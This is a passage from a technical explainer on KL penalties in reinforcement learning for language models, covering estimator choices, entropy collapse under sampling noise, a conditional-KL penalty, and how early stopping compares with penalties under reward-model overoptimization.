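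In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with all four arrangements, at values of β from 0.05 to 1. The table lists their results next to the objective that each arrangement follows on average when a response counts as a single action.

| Estimator and place | Penalty that the average update follows | Optimal probability of D at β = 1 | Training runs |
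|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 23% | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | 100% | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL | 71% | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | No optimum | Partial or complete collapse |

Working out the average explains the last row. Subtracting the forward KL from the penalty lowers the penalty when the policy stops giving responses that the reference model gives, and this reduction grows without limit as the probability of A goes to zero. K1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, and it did in the stable runs. Shah and colleagues suggest that the other runs were unstable because K1's zero-average term adds noise.

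Of the two stable arrangements, K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which the training didn't cover. For Llama, the advantages were 16% and 4%. Some of the advantage may come from a difference in penalty strength at equal β. For example, on a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, the optimal pass rate at β = 0.05 is nearly 100% with the reverse KL and 95.5% with the forward KL.

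Tang and Munos found little difference between using K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001. The policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two divergences are nearly equal. But when they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with no reward, the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while using K3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

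The imitation experiment can also be used to test any training program, by switching off the reward, starting the policy away from the reference model, and checking whether the reverse KL falls. A slow fall doesn't prove that the gradient is right, since minimizing the forward KL also moves the policy toward the reference model. Comparing the program's gradient with the exact gradient, on a model small enough to calculate it, shows whether it is right.

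Responses usually have many tokens, and programs usually apply the estimator to each one. The resulting loss leaves out how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. With K3, the loss penalizes the forward KL at each point the policy reaches, and Tang and Munos note that the resulting gradient isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole responses. The forward-KL optimum in the table, like the earlier formulas for GRPO, is therefore exact only when a whole response is treated as one action.

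Samples can also be slightly out of date, because GRPO makes several updates with responses from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* recommends the same correction as Vojnovic and Yun, which is to multiply each K3 term by the weight $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. The weight matters even when the two policies are equal and it is therefore 1, because its derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient.

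With corrected gradients, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model finished training at 50.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. GRPO reached 33.5%, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, reached 44.7%. These scores don't isolate the effect of the weight, because the corrected method also changed GRPO's clipping, filtered the prompts and kept updating the reference model. A version with a forward KL penalty reached 48.3%, so the direction of the divergence seems to have mattered less than the other changes.

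### Networks that cannot represent the target

Even with a correct gradient, the network may be unable to represent the target. With right-or-wrong rewards, a weak penalty can then favor one memorized answer over a varied but imperfect mixture, as we saw earlier. Dymetman explains that networks are prone to this because memorizing one correct answer is easy, while giving all correct answers in the reference model's proportions requires the right probabilities at every point where those answers branch.

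In the three-token experiment described earlier, the narrowing happens in stages. The checker requires the third token to equal the first, but the policy conditions the third token only on the second.

| β | Output of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Spread over about 19 of the 27 sequences, with 37% on the most common |
| 0.2 | 97% on the three sequences that repeat one token |
| 0.1 | 97% on one sequence |
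| 0.01 | 99.6% on one sequence |

The network's limits explain only part of this narrowing. If a policy is always correct, each middle token can occur with only one outer token, so the policy covers at most three of the nine correct sequences. But it can still cover more than one. A policy that draws its first token at random and copies it twice is always correct, and with suitable probabilities it is closer to the reference model than any policy that always produces the same sequence. It therefore scores higher on $J$ at every positive β, so the final narrowing to one sequence must come from the path of training.

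Dymetman's other experiment supports the same conclusion. Training also collapsed when the network could represent the target, but starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. A developer can use the same restart to tell whether training failed because of the path the optimizer took or because the network can't represent the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the target, which can itself be narrow. Comparing the probability ratios between correct answers in the trained model and the reference model can separate the two explanations. Under right-or-wrong rewards, the target has the same ratios as the reference model. If the trained model mostly gives one correct answer but has kept those ratios, the narrowness was already in the target. If the ratios have changed, the model has departed from the target.

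Suppose a checker accepts B and C, and the trained policy answers B 90% of the time, C 5% and A 5%. B's probability has tripled and C's has fallen by almost three quarters, a combination that no value of β can produce. The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, after removing wrong answers from both, measures this departure. It is 0.31 here and zero at the target for every β. The comparison should include answers sampled from the reference model, because samples from the policy will seldom contain answers that training has made unlikely. With graded rewards, the developer has to subtract $r(y)/\beta$ from each log-ratio before comparing them.

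### Noise that accumulates over many updates

Random sampling can also change the ratios. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect by giving every sampled response a reward of 1. The average update is then zero, since no response is better than another, but each individual update still changes the model.

If two answers are equally likely and an update raises or lowers the log-odds between them by 0.5 with equal chance, one answer ends up at 62% and the other at 38% either way, so entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.66. The paper's theorem generalizes this by showing that if entropy is a concave function of the network's parameters along every possible update, average entropy after the update is no higher than before. The guaranteed drop in entropy per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate and inversely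 proportional to the number of samples.

With two answers and one adjustable log-odds, the concavity assumption holds only while the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%. Above that, small noise with an average of zero raises the expected entropy. The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas most developers train with more complicated optimizers. So it describes a plausible way for training to reduce diversity, but doesn't guarantee that every long run will do so.

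A common alternative explanation is that models sample likely answers more often and so reinforce them more often. To test it, Huang and colleagues gave every response a reward of −1. Training then pushes likely answers down more often, but the average update is still zero and the theorem makes the same prediction. Suppose B has a probability of 70% and C 30%, and the learning rate is 1. Sampling B raises the entropy by 0.05 and sampling C lowers it by 0.15, so entropy falls by about 0.01 on average. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, entropy followed this pattern. It rose often, occasionally dropped by a large amount, and declined over the long term.

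In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting an average reward makes updates less noisy. The researchers found that it also slowed the fall in entropy, with a similar final training reward. A developer who suspects that noise is reducing the variety of a model's outputs can repeat the run with more samples per update. If the outputs stay more varied at the same accuracy, noise caused some of the loss.

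Total entropy is a poor measure of that variety. With pass rate $t$, it splits into

$$H(\pi)=h(t)+t\,H(\text{correct answers})+(1-t)\,H(\text{wrong answers}),$$

where $h(t)\le 0.69$ is the entropy of being right or wrong. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If the two entropies are 60 and 20, raising the pass rate from 30% to 80% cuts the total from about 49 to 29 even though the correct answers remain just as varied.

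This led them to penalize only the divergence among correct answers, which was 0.31 in the example above. Unlike ordinary KL, their *conditional KL* does not penalize raising the pass rate or changing the mixture of wrong answers. If the policy can be any distribution, the filtered model is the only optimum under this penalty at every positive β, not only in the limit.

To apply the penalty, the program computes the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for each correct answer and subtracts the average over the correct answers in its group. It lowers the reward of correct answers with above-average log-ratios and raises the reward of those below average. If $n$ of the $G$ samples in a group are correct, the average gradient is $(n-1)/G$ times that of the conditional KL. The main comparison uses four samples per problem, and the penalty has no effect when fewer than two are correct,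 so it preserves variety least on the hardest problems.

Across 20 passes through the MATH training problems, conditional KL with a coefficient of 1 preserved variety among correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a coefficient of 0.3, and reached higher accuracy. Training without a penalty did better on test problems similar to the training set but collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. The runs used one small model and one random seed, and the theory doesn't cover how training carries over to new problems.

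### Early stopping and penalties

A model can also miss the target because training ended too soon. For one update rule, stopping early is exactly equivalent to a penalty. If each step multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales, then after $k$ steps without a penalty, the policy is the target for $\beta=1/(k\eta)$.

Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path. With one adjustable score per response, it raises a rare response such as D slowly at first. In the four-response example, we can stop unpenalized gradient ascent when its KL divergence matches that of the target at β = 1:

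| | Target at β = 1 | Gradient ascent, stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference model | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Probability of D | 23% | About 9% |
| Average proxy reward | 1.48 | About 1.2 |
| Average true reward | 0.56 | About 0.88 |

Early stopping does better here because training reaches the good common answers before the overrated rare one. With more training, the policy would end at "always D". The stopped policy isn't a target for any β. A target's log-ratios rise linearly with reward, with slope $1/\beta$, but in the stopped policy the gap between A and B gives β = 0.3 and the gap between B and D gives β of about 2.

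Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made this comparison with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy rewards, but the score from the stronger "gold" reward model was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, so the researchers set it to zero in their other experiments, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

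The dual form predicts the higher proxy reward, because a target has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that this higher reward also means the penalized runs learned different policies, even though their gold scores matched. PPO complicates the comparison, since it limits how far each update moves from a recent policy even without an explicit KL penalty. Gao and colleagues didn't know why this seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty.

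*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes how the gold score in that study rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. The tilting formula also gives a square root when proxy rewards are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The target's proxy reward then rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The later decline requires errors in the proxy reward. Researchers have since found a similar rise and fall in preference optimization without a separate reward model.

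Penalties look more useful when an automatic checker supplies the reward. In Tang and Munos's mathematics runs, stronger regularization gave the same training reward at a smaller divergence, and runs with no effective penalty had the largest divergence at that reward. The proxy and true rewards agree on the training problems, so a higher training reward at a given divergence is also a higher true reward.

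Even with a perfect checker, a model can get worse on new problems as training continues. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, then made that checkpoint the reference model and continued training. The training reward kept rising while accuracy on AIME fell. Penalties with β up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, and β = 1 prevented both the fall and any further improvement. The objective averages over training prompts, so a policy can move closer to its target while getting worse on other prompts. A held-out test is therefore necessary to determine when to stop.

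The direction of the KL penalty is unlikely to have caused the decline in accuracy, though the researchers blame the reverse KL's tendency to favor a few modes. Their main runs put K3 in the loss, where it follows the forward KL at each token, and the squared estimator did no better. Adding a correct answer from the reference model to every group of samples did keep accuracy from declining.
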